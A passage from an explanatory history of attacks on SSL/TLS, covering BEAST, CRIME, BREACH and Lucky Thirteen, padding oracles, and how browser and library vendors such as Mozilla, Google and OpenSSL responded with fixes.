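For the guess "7", the attacker computes 37 XOR 5A XOR C1 = AC. The browser XORs AC with C1 and encrypts a block that ends in 6D, so the ciphertext does not match C_4. For the second guess, "3", the attacker uses the new IV in the calculation. All eight bytes of the cipher input now match the original block, so the ciphertext matches C_4 and the attacker learns that the cookie's value begins with 3.

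To find the next character, the attacker shortens the path to "/A". The rest of the request moves one byte earlier, so the fourth block becomes ": SID=31", and again only its last byte is unknown. This cookie uses the sixteen hexadecimal digits, so each character takes 8.5 guesses on average and the whole identifier takes about 136. Without control of the block boundaries, the attacker could face a block of eight unknown digits, which has about 4.3 billion possible values.

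### Getting chosen blocks into the connection

Duong and Rizzo list three capabilities the attacker needs. The first is capturing the encrypted traffic, for example on a shared wireless network. The second is making the victim's browser send requests that carry the cookie, with a path the attacker chooses. An image tag on any page could do this if it pointed to an address on the shop's server.

The third capability was to add chosen blocks to a request the browser was still sending. The guesses have to travel over the same connection as the original request, because another connection would use another key. Ordinary requests do not work, because the attacker has to control the first block of the record and each request starts with fixed text such as "GET /". Duong spent weeks trying to get around this with XMLHttpRequest, the standard way for JavaScript to send requests, but failed.

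Three browser features did allow it: Java's URLConnection, Microsoft's Silverlight plugin and an early version of WebSockets, which lets a page keep open a two-way channel to a server. A Java applet could start a POST request, which carries data after its headers, and keep adding to that data. Each time the applet flushed its output, Java sent a new record on the same connection.

WebSockets needed no plugin but put a zero byte in front of each message, so the attacker could not control the whole first block. Duong and Rizzo solved this by sending two blocks. They chose the first so that it would encrypt to a ciphertext they had already seen, which let them calculate the input for the second, a block they controlled completely. But the designers of WebSockets had started scrambling messages with a random mask in response to another attack, so this method no longer worked by the time of the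 demonstration.

That left Java, but an applet from the attacker's site still had to get past the same-origin policy, the browser rules that limit how a page from one site can interact with another. Duong found a Java bug that let it do so. Some observers concluded that this bug was the real attack. Duong replied that the bug let an applet send requests and perhaps read the responses, but not read the cookies the browser already held, which BEAST decrypted.

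In September 2011 Duong and Rizzo demonstrated BEAST at the Ekoparty security conference, recovering a PayPal cookie within minutes. They had chosen PayPal because its servers were configured correctly, and according to Duong no packet from BEAST ever reached those servers. Earlier authors had described attacks on chained IVs in theory, but BEAST used code running in the victim's browser to carry out a practical attack on TLS. Outside experts admired this practical attack most. The Tor Project's *Tor and the BEAST SSL attack* called it "no mean feat", and Zdrnja (2011), in *Beauty and the BEAST*, praised the pair for putting the idea into practice.

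### A fix that broke fewer sites

Duong and Rizzo had sent their draft to Google, Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft, Opera and Oracle months earlier. Much of the work on a fix took place in a Mozilla bug report that dveditz opened under the title *Rizzo/Duong chosen plaintext attack (BEAST) on SSL/TLS 1.0*. TLS 1.1 had already solved the problem in 2006, but few servers supported it, and an attacker could often make browsers fall back to SSL 3.0 anyway.

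Duong and Rizzo recommended OpenSSL's empty records, and Google tried them in test versions of Chrome. Some Oracle servers closed the connection, and Google withdrew the change. Brian Smith of Mozilla found that many programs built on OpenSSL had switched the defence off, often through a general compatibility setting. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's TLS code, later explained in ImperialViolet's *BEAST followup* (2012) why empty records caused failures. Many TLS libraries passed an empty record on as a read of zero bytes, which the software using the library treated as the end of the data.

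Xuelei Fan, who worked on Java security at Oracle, suggested putting one byte in the extra record instead of none. The browser would put the first of its n bytes in one record and the other n-1 in the next, a method that became known as 1/n-1 record splitting. With 8-byte blocks, the first block then holds one byte of data and seven bytes of the MAC. An attacker testing a guess against that block would have to match all seven MAC bytes by chance, with odds of 1 in 2^56. The second record's IV is also unpredictable, provided the browser encrypts both records before sending either.

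Smith asked whether the first record could hold more data, to reduce the overhead. Oracle's developers replied that seven bytes of data would leave only one byte of MAC in the block, which might let an attacker confirm guesses by repeating them.

It was unclear whether splitting would break fewer sites. Yngve Pettersen of Opera tested about 610,000 servers and found that roughly 0.15%, or more than 900, failed with either method. These figures were rough, because some servers that failed his test worked in a real browser.

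Chrome 15 turned on record splitting but withdrew it within days because users could not log in to several large sites. The sites fixed the problem, and Chrome 16 kept the feature. A second Mozilla report, *Servers intolerant to 1/n-1 record splitting*, listed failures that included the billing site of the Japanese phone company NTT East, Verizon's login and Websense's corporate web filter. Many of the affected programs assumed that a single read would return the whole request, which was usually true but which TCP had never guaranteed.

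Mozilla disabled splitting in Firefox 9 and planned to do the same in the next three versions, since there was no longer a known way to carry out the attack through Firefox's own code. Smith persuaded the release managers to leave it on from Firefox 10 onwards. He argued that later features might make the attack possible again and that Mozilla had an informal agreement with the other browser makers. The agreement mattered because the first browser to make the change got the complaints when sites failed. Langley described phoning and emailing site after site, and was relieved when Microsoft turned splitting on in Internet Explorer in January 2012, because the same sites then failed there too. The browser changes did not protect Java applets, which used Java's own TLS code, so Oracle had to fix that code separately.

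Server operators could do little about the flaw itself. TLS 1.0 keeps a separate chain of IVs for each direction, and BEAST attacked the one from browser to server, so Ristic (2011) pointed out in *Mitigating the BEAST attack on TLS* that sending empty records from the server did not help. Compression would have stopped the attack, but too few browsers supported it, and in 2012 the CRIME attack showed that compression was itself unsafe.

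The server could, however, choose RC4, which has no IV chain because it is a stream cipher. Google's servers already preferred it, partly because of CBC's history, and other sites were now advised to do the same. That advice held until researchers published new attacks on RC4 in 2013. Even in 2011, the defence may have failed in Chrome, whose False Start feature let the browser send data before it had checked the server's Finished message. A man in the middle could use this to make the browser send its first request with a block cipher. Langley agreed that this would defeat the RC4 defence if a plugin could add data to such a request, but he knew of no way to do that through Chrome's own TLS code.

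### An old flaw and a working exploit

ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011), published on the day of the demonstration, gave Langley's view that Duong and Rizzo had neither found nor claimed to have found a new flaw in TLS. They had told Mozilla the same. MITRE, which assigns reference numbers to vulnerabilities, at first gave BEAST a number from 2004, the year of Bard's first paper, and changed it only because Opera had already published one from 2011. CERT (2011), a US centre that coordinates security warnings, credited the pair with "the practical attack against this vulnerability".

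Langley also thought that a man in the middle had easier options. One was SSL stripping, in which the attacker intercepts an unencrypted page and keeps the victim from reaching the encrypted site. Another was to tamper with scripts that an encrypted page loaded over an unencrypted connection. This objection was fair for most sites in 2011 but weaker for PayPal, one of the few that used HSTS. HSTS requires browsers to connect only over encryption, which blocks SSL stripping but did not stop BEAST.

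Duong and Rizzo argued that the world had ignored Bard's warnings because they came without a practical exploit. Duong later recalled that vendors kept asking for working code and that at one point none of them seemed to want to patch. The Mozilla discussion partly supports his account. Langley wrote there that the attack was "way down my list of problems", and Mozilla decided against a fix in Firefox 6.

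Engineers at Google and Mozilla were writing patches before any exploit existed. Fan had proposed record splitting by then, and Opera released a fix before the demonstration. In 2002, OpenSSL had acted in response to just an email. Vendors had long known how to stop the attack, but every defence broke some websites. The demonstration seems to have made vendors more willing to accept this breakage. Chrome, Internet Explorer and Firefox turned on record splitting for ordinary users within about four months.

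## CRIME and compression before encryption

In September 2012, a year after BEAST, Duong and Rizzo presented CRIME, a second way to steal login cookies. It worked against every version of TLS and every cipher suite, including the RC4 suites that sites had adopted to stop BEAST. CRIME exploited an optional feature of the record layer that compressed data before encrypting it.

### How compression gives a secret away

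Encryption hides a record's content but not its length. Compression makes the length depend on the content, because repetitive text shrinks more. An attacker who can place text near a secret can therefore tell from the length whether the two match.

Suppose a shop's cookie is "sessionid=7c4e19" and the attacker knows its name but not its value. The attacker makes the victim's browser request the path "/sessionid=3":

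```
GET /sessionid=3 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: sessionid=7c4e19
```

DEFLATE, the most common compression method on the internet, replaces a repeated string with an instruction to go back a certain number of bytes and copy a certain number from there. When DEFLATE reaches the cookie, it finds "sessionid=" 50 bytes earlier.

| Path | Compressed form of the cookie |
|---|---|
| /sessionid=3 | Go back 50 bytes, copy 10, then "7c4e19" |
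| /sessionid=7 | Go back 50 bytes, copy 11, then "c4e19" |

The right guess leaves one fewer character to write out, so the compressed request is shorter. The attacker then tries "/sessionid=70", "/sessionid=71" and so on. Finding six hexadecimal digits this way takes at most 96 guesses, compared with up to 16.8 million when guessing the whole value at once. ritter.vg's *Details on CRIME* (2012) gives a similar example with a simplified compressor, in which a 195-byte request shrinks to 187 bytes with a wrong guess and 186 with the right one.

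Real DEFLATE output is noisier because, after replacing the repeats, the algorithm applies Huffman coding, which gives common characters short codes and rare ones long codes. A wrong guess can therefore shrink the request just because the guessed character is common elsewhere in it. Code lengths also differ by single bits, but an eavesdropper sees the request's length only in whole bytes, so a saving of a few bits may not show.

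The attacker can cancel out most of this noise by sending each guess twice, with the same characters in a different order. *BREACH* (Gluck, Harris and Prado, 2013) illustrates this with a secret that follows the known text "canary=" and the filler "{}", whose characters cannot occur in the secret.

| Guess | Size with the guess right after "canary=" | Size with "{}" in between |
|---|---|---|
| a | 99 | 100 |
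| b | 98 | 98 |

The guess "b" gives the smallest sizes only because "b" is a common character. It is wrong, since moving it next to the known text does not change the size. The correct guess is "a", which saves a byte when moved there.

An earlier form of this method, Duong and Rizzo's Two Tries, used the limit on how far back DEFLATE can copy, about 32,000 bytes in the usual software. The attacker sent each guess in two requests, one with the guess within that distance of the cookie and one with it just beyond. The compressed requests differed in length only if the guess was right.

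### Eleven years of warnings

The cryptographer John Kelsey described the leak on a mailing list in September 2001. In *Compression side channel* (Kelsey, 2001), he reported extracting 16- and 32-digit PINs from compressed and encrypted messages with a few thousand chosen texts. The right PIN was among his top 20 candidates 60 to 70% of the time. He thought the idea might matter for some real systems but considered most of his attacks "out in academic-land".

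Danisch (2001) replied the next day, in *Compression side channel*, that the mistake was to compress a secret together with text an attacker might have chosen, and suggested the remedy of compressing each part separately.

In the most powerful attack in Kelsey's *Compression and Information Leakage of Plaintext* (2002), the attacker adds text to a secret, observes the length of the output and uses it to choose the next text. Alawatugoda, Stebila and Boyd identify this as the method behind CRIME in *Protecting encrypted cookies from compression side-channel attacks* (2014). Kelsey also noted that the leak reveals plaintext rather than keys and comes from the compression algorithm rather than a faulty implementation.

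The paper mentioned that TLS could compress data but discussed the attacks mostly in the abstract. It did not anticipate how easily an attacker could get the necessary access through a victim's browser.

At the time, many people thought compression made encryption stronger. Murdoch (2003), in *Possible security weaknesses incurred by compression before encryption*, told the developers of the encryption program GnuPG that Kelsey's paper contradicted this belief.

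TLS 1.0 let the two sides negotiate compression, but the only option it defined was to leave data uncompressed. *Transport Layer Security Protocol Compression Methods* (Hollenbeck, 2004) added DEFLATE, mainly for long connections that carried bulky formats such as XML. Its security section states that the document does not alter the TLS threat model, then warns that an eavesdropper may learn more from a message's length if the sender compressed it first. It does not tell implementers how to address this risk.

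In 2011 Langley raised a similar worry about the compression of request headers in SPDY, Google's faster alternative to HTTP. He wrote in ImperialViolet's *CRIME* (2012) that he never had time to find out whether an attack was viable.

### Six requests per byte

Like BEAST, CRIME required an attacker who could see the victim's traffic and make the victim's browser send requests to the target site. The browser and server also both had to support compression, either in TLS or in SPDY. CRIME did not need the plugins or browser bugs that BEAST had relied on. Ordinary image tags were enough to send the requests, although a script made the attack faster.

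Duong and Rizzo's slides, *The CRIME attack* (2012), describe an efficient method for attacking TLS compression that adapts BEAST's trick of moving boundaries. TLS splits a request that exceeds the 16,384-byte record limit into multiple records and, according to the slides, compresses each one separately.

1. The attacker pads the path so that the first record ends just after the first unknown byte of the cookie.
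2. The attacker now knows everything in that record except one byte, and compresses a copy of it for each possible value.
3. The attacker compares these lengths with the length of the real record and discards the values that do not match.
4. If several values remain, the attacker repeats the process with different padding.

The attacker does most of the guessing offline, so a single request can rule out many values. If each request ruled out half the remaining values, six requests would identify a character with 64 possible values. Duong and Rizzo reported an average of six requests per byte with their best algorithm. The method required the attacker to use the same version of the compression software as the victim.

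SPDY was easier to attack because it carried its compression history from one request to the next. Later requests became so small that the software switched to a fixed Huffman table, in which each character takes seven to nine bits. A correct guess therefore saved about a byte, which an attacker could see on the network. Duong called this attack "100% reliable" in a report to Mozilla, *SPDY compression infoleak (CRIME)*.

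The slides put the share of vulnerable browsers, Chrome and Firefox, at 45% and the share of servers with TLS compression at 40%. Qualys' *CRIME* gives a similar 42% for servers, but estimates that only about 7% of browsers visiting the Qualys site supported compression. Chrome had switched it off by then. Firefox had never enabled TLS compression and was vulnerable only through SPDY.

Outsiders worked out the attack before Duong and Rizzo presented it. The two had revealed that it abused an optional feature of every SSL and TLS version, but would not name the feature. Computerwoche's *'CRIME' attack abuses SSL/TLS data compression feature to hijack HTTPS sessions* reports that Thomas Pornin, a cryptography architect from Quebec, guessed on a Saturday that the feature was compression and proposed an attack that fitted the description. Other people posted working code, and Rizzo confirmed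 the guess the following Thursday, about a week before the presentation.

### Switching compression off

Duong and Rizzo had again warned the browser makers in advance. Chrome stopped offering TLS compression, and Chrome 21 and Firefox 15 stopped compressing SPDY headers. Firefox's patch set the compression software to store data unchanged in a valid format, so servers did not need an update.

These patches caused far less trouble than the fix for BEAST. Compression was optional in TLS, and either side could decline it without breaking the connection. Few browsers had used it. According to Alawatugoda and colleagues, all major browsers had disabled it by December 2014, although 7.2% of websites still had it enabled. TLS 1.3 later removed compression.

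SPDY's users had more to lose from disabling compression. A Mozilla engineer wrote in the bug report that header compression had shrunk more than three-quarters of Firefox's requests by at least 95%. For Chrome 22, Langley wrote a more selective fix that restored much of the benefit. The compressor could match a cookie only against an entire, identical earlier cookie, so guessing its first character no longer made the request smaller.

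Langley's patch dealt with the cause, the mixing of a secret with an attacker's text. Switching off TLS compression stopped that mixing in only one place. Record lengths were still visible, and websites still compressed the pages they handed to TLS. In the CRIME slides, Duong and Rizzo warned that this HTTP compression "may be a bigger problem" than the other two kinds, though they had not yet tested an attack on it. Qualys told its readers that HTTP response compression was not vulnerable to CRIME.

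### BREACH and compressed web pages

In 2013, Gluck and colleagues showed that the problem remained after the patches. Their attack, BREACH, targets the page that the server sends back. It works only if the site compresses its pages and the page contains both a secret and some text from the request. Cookies travel in the headers, which HTTP compression does not cover, so BREACH recovers secrets from the page itself, such as CSRF tokens. A site puts these random values in its pages and requires them with later requests, to stop other sites from forging requests in the user's name.

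Microsoft's Outlook Web Access met all the conditions. Its pages repeated the requested web address and contained a log-off link with the token after "canary=". The attacker put "canary=" and a guess in the address, then measured the size of the response. Gluck and colleagues recovered the whole token about 95% of the time, often in under 30 seconds, using thousands of requests.

They knew of no "clean, effective, practical solution". Disabling HTTP compression stops the attack but makes sites much slower. Another option is to mask the secret S by generating a new random value P for each response and sending P together with P XOR S. The server can recover S, but the text in the page changes every time, so an attacker can't build on earlier guesses. Masking doubles the length of each secret and requires changes to every page that contains one.

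Adding a random amount of filler to each response is simpler but weaker. An attacker can repeat each request N times and average the lengths, which reduces the error in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred repeats reduce it to a tenth. Gluck and colleagues concluded that filler slows the attack only slightly. That may understate its value if a site also limits requests, since a hundred repeats would turn a few thousand requests into several hundred thousand. On their website, *SSL, GONE IN 30 SECONDS* (2013), they now call one tool that randomises response sizes "very effective", but still rank random filler near the bottom of their general list of defences.

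Separating secrets from the rest of the page looks more promising. Alawatugoda and colleagues tested this on the front-end code of ten leading websites, using a filter that removed likely secrets before compression. Ordinary compression reduced the code by an average factor of 5.42, compared with 5.20 with the filter and 1.55 with a fixed dictionary, which does not adapt to the page. The researchers also proved that filtering protects the secrets if the filter finds all of them.

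Attackers also improved their methods. In 2016 Dimitris Karakostas and Dionysis Zindros used BREACH to steal private messages from Gmail and Facebook (Threatpost, *BREACH Attacks Revived to Steal Private Messages from Gmail, Facebook*). The same year, Mathy Vanhoef and Tom Van Goethem presented HEIST (Help Net Security, *CRIME, TIME, BREACH and HEIST*). HEIST measured the size of responses from inside the browser, so the attacker no longer had to watch the network.

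The leak remains open because websites still depend on HTTP compression. Ristić writes in *Bulletproof TLS Guide* that TLS compression was "easy to let go", whereas HTTP compression has a large effect on speed and cost. In December 2025, Aikido's *github.com/basecamp/thruster is vulnerable to BREACH Attacks* reported that Basecamp's web proxy, Thruster, had lacked defences against BREACH until version 0.1.17. Researchers are still working on safer compressors. *Prexion* (2025) describes one that randomly leaves some repeated strings uncompressed, and reports attack success rates below 5% with the recommended settings.

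### Whose fault is a leak between two sound parts?

CRIME works even if DEFLATE and the encryption are both free of mistakes. In the standard security test for encryption, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one, and has to say which it was. A cipher passes if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than chance. The messages must be of equal length because ordinary encryption does not hide length.

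A cipher that hides which of two equal-length messages was encrypted can fail to do so if the messages are compressed first. Suppose an attacker chooses a thousand copies of the letter "a" as one message and a thousand random letters as the other. The first compresses to a small fraction of the size of the second, so the length of the ciphertext reveals which one was encrypted.

Padding every record to the same length would hide the difference but give up the bandwidth that compression saved. For this reason, Alawatugoda and colleagues call the leak "fundamentally unavoidable" to some extent, and they try to protect only particular secrets within a message.

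This defence of TLS's designers is reasonable for BREACH, where the website compresses the page before TLS receives it, but weaker for CRIME. TLS handles application data as a string of bytes, with nothing to mark which bytes are a cookie and which are a path, so it could not compress them separately as Danisch advised. That made TLS a poor place to offer compression, and the IETF warned about the leak in the same document that added DEFLATE.

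The designers of HTTP/2, the successor to SPDY, knew about CRIME and gave the protocol a new header compression scheme called HPACK. A security reviewer for the IETF judged that HPACK adequately addressed all known problems but advised planning for a future "CRIME++" that might still break it.

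## Lucky Thirteen, padding checks and the retreat to RC4

In the CBC suites of SSL 3.0 and TLS, the receiver must process the padding before it can check the MAC. Researchers exploited this order in three attacks between 2001 and 2013, two of them after programmers thought they had fixed the problem. Many sites had already switched to RC4 because of BEAST, and RC4 needs no padding, but it turned out to have a worse problem.

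### Krawczyk on the order of encryption and authentication

In 2001 the three main encryption protocols combined the cipher and the MAC differently. SSL computed a MAC of the message and encrypted the two together. IPsec encrypted the message and then computed a MAC of the ciphertext. SSH encrypted the message and sent a MAC of the plaintext alongside the ciphertext.

The cryptographers Hugo Krawczyk and Ran Canetti had already proved that IPsec's order stays secure with any good cipher and any good MAC. In *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, Krawczyk (2001) showed that this is false for the other two orders, by building a cipher that is perfectly secret on its own but reveals the plaintext when used in SSL's order.

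The cipher first turns each bit into two, then XORs the result with a random keystream. A 0 becomes 00, a 1 becomes either 01 or 10, and the receiver rejects 11 as invalid. An attacker who wants to know one bit of a password flips both of the ciphertext bits that carry it, which flips the same two bits under the encryption:

| Password bit | Encoded as | After the flip | Receiver's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
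| 0 | 00 | 11 | Rejects the message |
| 1 | 01 or 10 | 10 or 01 | Decodes it as 1 again and accepts |

The MAC does not prevent this attack, because the sender computed it before the encoding. If the bit is 1, the decoded message is unchanged and its MAC is still correct. The attacker learns the bit by seeing whether the receiver accepts the message, and can recover the whole password over many logins. IPsec computes the MAC over the ciphertext, so any change to the ciphertext would make the MAC fail, whatever the bit was.

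Krawczyk admitted that nobody would naturally choose this cipher, but noted that people often encode data before encrypting it, for instance to pad it. He also proved that SSL's order is secure with CBC mode or with a stream cipher, and concluded that the implementations then in use "are safe". He warned that a harmless-looking change to the encryption could invalidate this conclusion.

TLS padding was such a change. As with the two-bit code, the sender adds it after computing the MAC and before encrypting, and the receiver rejects it if it is malformed. On 20 September 2001 Möller told the TLS working group that Krawczyk's conclusion did not hold if an attacker could tell a padding error from a MAC error. In the same message, which OpenSSL later reproduced, he added that Serge Vaudenay had presented essentially this attack at the same conference, on the evening before Krawczyk's talk.

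### One byte from a padding oracle

A padding oracle is any server behaviour that reveals to an attacker whether a decrypted message had valid padding. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed how to use such an oracle to decrypt any block.

Suppose the attacker has copied a ciphertext block C_i and the block before it, C_(i-1), and wants the last byte of the plaintext P_i. The attacker sends the server a made-up record whose last two blocks are

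C_(i-1) XOR M, followed by C_i

where M is a mask of the attacker's choice. The server decrypts the last block as

D(C_i) XOR C_(i-1) XOR M = P_i XOR M

so the attacker can alter the hidden plaintext at will without knowing what it is.

For example, the block "Cookie: SID=31d4" ends in the character "4", which is 34 in hexadecimal. If the mask's last byte is 33, the altered block ends in 07. The server checks whether the seven bytes before it are also 07, finds that they aren't and reports bad padding. If the mask's last byte is 34, the altered block ends in 00, which is valid padding with no filler. The MAC is still wrong, so the server reports a MAC error instead, and the attacker learns that the plaintext byte was 34. This byte has 256 possible masks, so finding the right one takes about 128 tries on average.

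Occasionally the padding is valid for another reason, such as the block ending in 01 01. The attacker can rule this out by changing the second-to-last byte and trying again. To get the next byte, the attacker sets the end of the mask to 35, which makes the last byte 01, and varies the byte before it until the server accepts 01 01. Recovering a 16-byte block takes about 2,048 tries.

This attack did not work against TLS without modification. TLS encrypts its alerts, so an eavesdropper cannot read which error the server reported. Either error also ends the session, and the next session has new keys. Vaudenay called such a server a "bomb oracle" because one wrong guess ends the session. An attacker could still test one guess at a block's last byte, with a 1 in 256 chance of being right. WTLS, a version of the protocol for mobile phones, sent padding errors unencrypted and let the session continue.

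Möller pointed out that the attacker might learn the type of error without reading the alert. If the server wrote the errors to a log file, the attacker could perhaps tell them apart by how much the file grew. OpenSSL merged the two errors in December 2001. Vaudenay proposed padding the message before authenticating it, so that the receiver could check the MAC first.

### Stealing an email password by timing

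Servers still answered sooner when the padding was bad, because they skipped the MAC check. In *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues (2003) used this difference in response time to recover the password that Microsoft's Outlook Express sends to a mail server.

They increased the difference by putting as much random data as TLS allowed before the two important blocks, so that the MAC took longer to compute. On a local network, with two switches and a firewall between the attacker and the server, a padding error took 21.57 milliseconds on average and a MAC error took 23.63. Individual measurements varied by nearly as much as this difference, so the attacker had to repeat each test.

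Every guess still ended the session, but Outlook kept starting new ones even though it detected the errors. By default it checked for mail every five minutes and logged in separately for each folder, sending the password in the same place each time. A user with five folders therefore gave the attacker 60 sessions an hour.

Canvel and colleagues also tried likely passwords first. With a dictionary of 712,786 eight-letter words, they calculated that 166 sessions would give an even chance of success, compared with 4,239 for a random string of eight bytes. If Outlook checked for mail every minute, 166 sessions would take about half an hour. However, they had to make the server accept only CBC suites, because Outlook preferred RC4.

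The fix was to compute a MAC even when the padding was bad, and OpenSSL released it on 19 February 2003. Kocher, the designer of SSL 3.0, thought such repairs were the programmers' responsibility. In his comments in *Swiss Researchers Find A Hole In SSL* (2003), he called the timing leak an implementation issue rather than a flaw in the protocol, though one that is easy to introduce and hard to eliminate. Canvel and colleagues replied to this kind of argument that OpenSSL had already been updated once, and that its timing leak had become easier to measure afterwards. They blamed the protocol itself for offering so many ways to go wrong, and the next ten years supported their view.

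### The gap that the standards left open

A server that finds bad padding cannot tell where the message ends, so it does not know which bytes the MAC should cover. In the TLS 1.1 and 1.2 standards, Dierks and Rescorla told implementers to have the server assume there was no padding. This left a small timing difference, but they wrote that it "is not believed to be large enough to be exploitable" (quoted by the cryptographer Matthew Green in *Attack of the week*, 2013).

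Möller had been less confident in February 2003, three years before TLS 1.1. In a mailing-list reply titled *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (2003), he wrote that if an attacker could count exactly how many blocks of input the MAC processed, "you have a problem that you cannot easily work around". He suggested that TLS 1.1 pad first, then compute the MAC, then encrypt, a change Canvel and colleagues had also asked for. When asked why he did not propose a MAC over the ciphertext, he agreed that this was the safest approach in general, but said that his version was easier to implement and that an improved protocol is more useful if many products adopt it. TLS 1.1 kept the old order, in which the MAC is computed before padding.

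Other people later noticed the gap but did not pursue it. Langley had written a comment in the TLS code of the Go programming language that described how an attacker could use it to decrypt a record byte by byte. The comment ended by noting that Go leaked only as much as OpenSSL did. In September 2012 Alfredo Pironti and colleagues identified effectively the same timing channel, but dismissed it as a way to decrypt records because they considered it too small to measure over a network.

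### Why thirteen was lucky

Nadhem AlFardan, a doctoral student at Royal Holloway, University of London, and his supervisor Kenny Paterson measured the timing difference on which their attack depends. It comes from how the hash function SHA-1 divides its input. SHA-1 processes data in 64-byte chunks, with one call to an internal compression function for each chunk. It also appends at least one marker byte and an eight-byte length, which leaves room for 55 bytes of data in a single chunk. The MAC in TLS runs the hash twice, with a key each time. It needs four compression calls for up to 55 bytes of data and five for 56 to 119 bytes.

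The MAC covers the data together with 13 other bytes: the eight-byte sequence number and the five-byte record header. AlFardan and Paterson (2013), in *Lucky Thirteen*, send the server a record that decrypts to exactly 64 bytes. As in Vaudenay's attack, the last of its four blocks is the secret block XORed with a mask. The server removes the padding and the 20-byte MAC, then hashes what remains:

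| End of the 64 bytes | Padding removed | Data left | With the 13 header bytes | Compression calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 01 | 2 | 42 | 55 | 4 |
| 00 | 1 | 43 | 56 | 5 |
| Invalid padding | 0 | 44 | 57 | 5 |

The server therefore answers slightly faster if the block ends in two valid padding bytes. Longer valid padding has the same effect but rarely occurs by chance. For the cookie block that ends in "d4" (64 34 in hexadecimal), the mask 65 35 produces the faster answer and reveals both characters.

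A single byte of valid padding doesn't change the timing, so the attacker has to find two bytes at once, trying up to 65,536 masks. The remaining 14 bytes of the block then take at most 256 masks each. AlFardan and Paterson note that the 13 extra bytes TLS includes in the MAC calculation help the attacker, but 12 would have helped more. A plaintext ending in 00 would then have left 55 bytes to hash, and the attacker could have started with a single byte.

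### Counting the connections

A compression call takes about 500 to 1,000 processor cycles, less than a microsecond. To test whether a difference this small could be detected over a network, AlFardan and Paterson connected a client, an attacker and a server running OpenSSL 1.0.1 to the same 100-megabit switch.

They began with an easier test, in which the attacker had to distinguish two chosen messages whose processing differed by at least four compression calls. The server's response times typically differed by about 2.5 microseconds. The attacker identified the right message 76% of the time with one measurement and every time with 128. To decrypt an unknown block, the attacker must detect a difference of a single call, which is roughly a quarter of that time.

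| What the attacker has | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| No help, plaintext can be anything | About 2^23 (8.4 million) per block |
| Plaintext known to use the 64 characters of base64 | About 2^19 (524,000) per block |
| Script in the victim's browser, base64 cookie | About 2^13 (8,192) per byte |

The largest figure, 2^23 sessions, comes from 65,536 masks with 128 measurements each. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that this many sessions would take about 64 hours on their equipment. They did not carry out the full attack on TLS, but they recovered single bytes next to a known byte, with a success rate of 93% after 2^15 sessions and 100% after 2^16.

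A browser script opens the connections automatically, each with the same cookie. It also adjusts the length of the request, as BEAST did, so that the last byte of the target block is the only unknown one. The attacker can then set the byte before it to 01 and has only 64 candidates for the last byte. Unlike BEAST, Lucky Thirteen doesn't need a plugin or a browser bug, because the script only has to start new connections.

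AlFardan and Paterson expected the attack to fail, or to need very large numbers of sessions, if the attacker was more than a couple of network hops from the server. On their website they wrote that the attack in its current form did not significantly endanger ordinary users. They said they had put so much work into it because they wanted weak options removed from TLS, and experience had taught them that only powerful, working attacks achieved this.

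The Lucky Thirteen paper judged the attack fully practical against DTLS, a variant of TLS for applications such as voice calls and games. DTLS does not have to end the session after a bad record, so the attacker can make every guess in the same session. The attacker can also send ten copies of each record in quick succession so that their delays add up. This method recovered two bytes with 2^19 trials and a success rate of 93%.

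Every open-source library that AlFardan and Paterson examined had at least a potential weakness. GnuTLS ignored the standards' advice and removed as much padding as the last byte specified, even if the padding was invalid. This limited the leak to the last byte of each block, and AlFardan and Paterson recovered up to four bits of that byte. CyaSSL did not check the padding properly and was open to an attack that Möller had described years earlier. PolarSSL followed the standards' advice on the MAC, but the attack did not work against its default configuration because it broke another rule by sending no alert after a decryption error.

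### Five hundred lines for one check

The server has to do the same amount of work whatever the padding contains. Adding a random delay before the server answers is not enough, because the attacker can average the delays out by taking more measurements.

AlFardan and Paterson first tried adding dummy compression calls to OpenSSL, so that every record of a given length needed the same number of calls. This reduced the timing difference in their easier test from 2.5 microseconds to 0.32. With 128 measurements, an attacker could still identify the right message 68% of the time, which is better than guessing.

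Langley wrote a stricter patch, which he explained in ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013). He wanted the processor to execute the same instructions and read the same memory locations whatever the padding, which rules out "if" statements that depend on secret data. The code instead computes masks that are all ones when a condition is true and all zeros when it is false, and combines them with the data.

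1. To check the padding, the code examines the last 255 bytes before the length byte, or as many as the record has. A mask discards the result for bytes that are not part of the padding.
2. To compute the MAC, it processes the last six or so hash chunks separately, since the padding can affect how many of them count. It produces a hash after each one and uses a mask to keep only the correct hash.
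3. To find the MAC that the sender attached, it reads every position where that MAC could be and assembles the bytes with more masks.

AlFardan and Paterson tested an early version and still found a timing difference. Langley measured 18,020 cycles for a record with a lot of padding and 18,004 for one with little. The cause was a single division, which Intel processors finish faster when the number being divided is smaller. He added a large constant to that number so that the division always took the full time. He thought the difference was probably too small to exploit, but did not want to worry about it again after programmers had twice thought they had solved the problem.

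The OpenSSL patch added around 500 lines of code and appeared in version 1.0.1d on 5 February 2013. Browsers could deploy record splitting on a server's behalf, but this patch had to be installed on each vulnerable server.

### Bugs in the repair

The patch did not cover a separate, faster OpenSSL routine that encrypted and hashed data together on processors with built-in AES instructions. Langley (2013), in *Make CBC decoding constant time*, switched that routine off until somebody could write a similar fix.

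The developers who fixed that routine forgot to check that a record was long enough to hold its stated padding. An attacker could send a record that decrypted to 32 bytes, all with the value 3F, which indicates 64 bytes of padding in total. The routine checked the 32 bytes it had, found them correct and skipped the MAC. Later code subtracted 64 from 32, and because the variable could not hold a negative number, the result was 4,294,967,264. The server then reported that the record was too long instead of a bad MAC.

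OpenSSL patched this bug, CVE-2016-2107, in May 2016, after it had been in the library for more than three years. The developer of TLS-Attacker, a testing tool, had found it by sending servers deliberately malformed records. The bug was hard to exploit because the attacker had to control both the connection and the text after the cookie. But it exposed information about the padding directly, without timing measurements, so the fix for Lucky Thirteen had made an easier attack than Lucky Thirteen possible.

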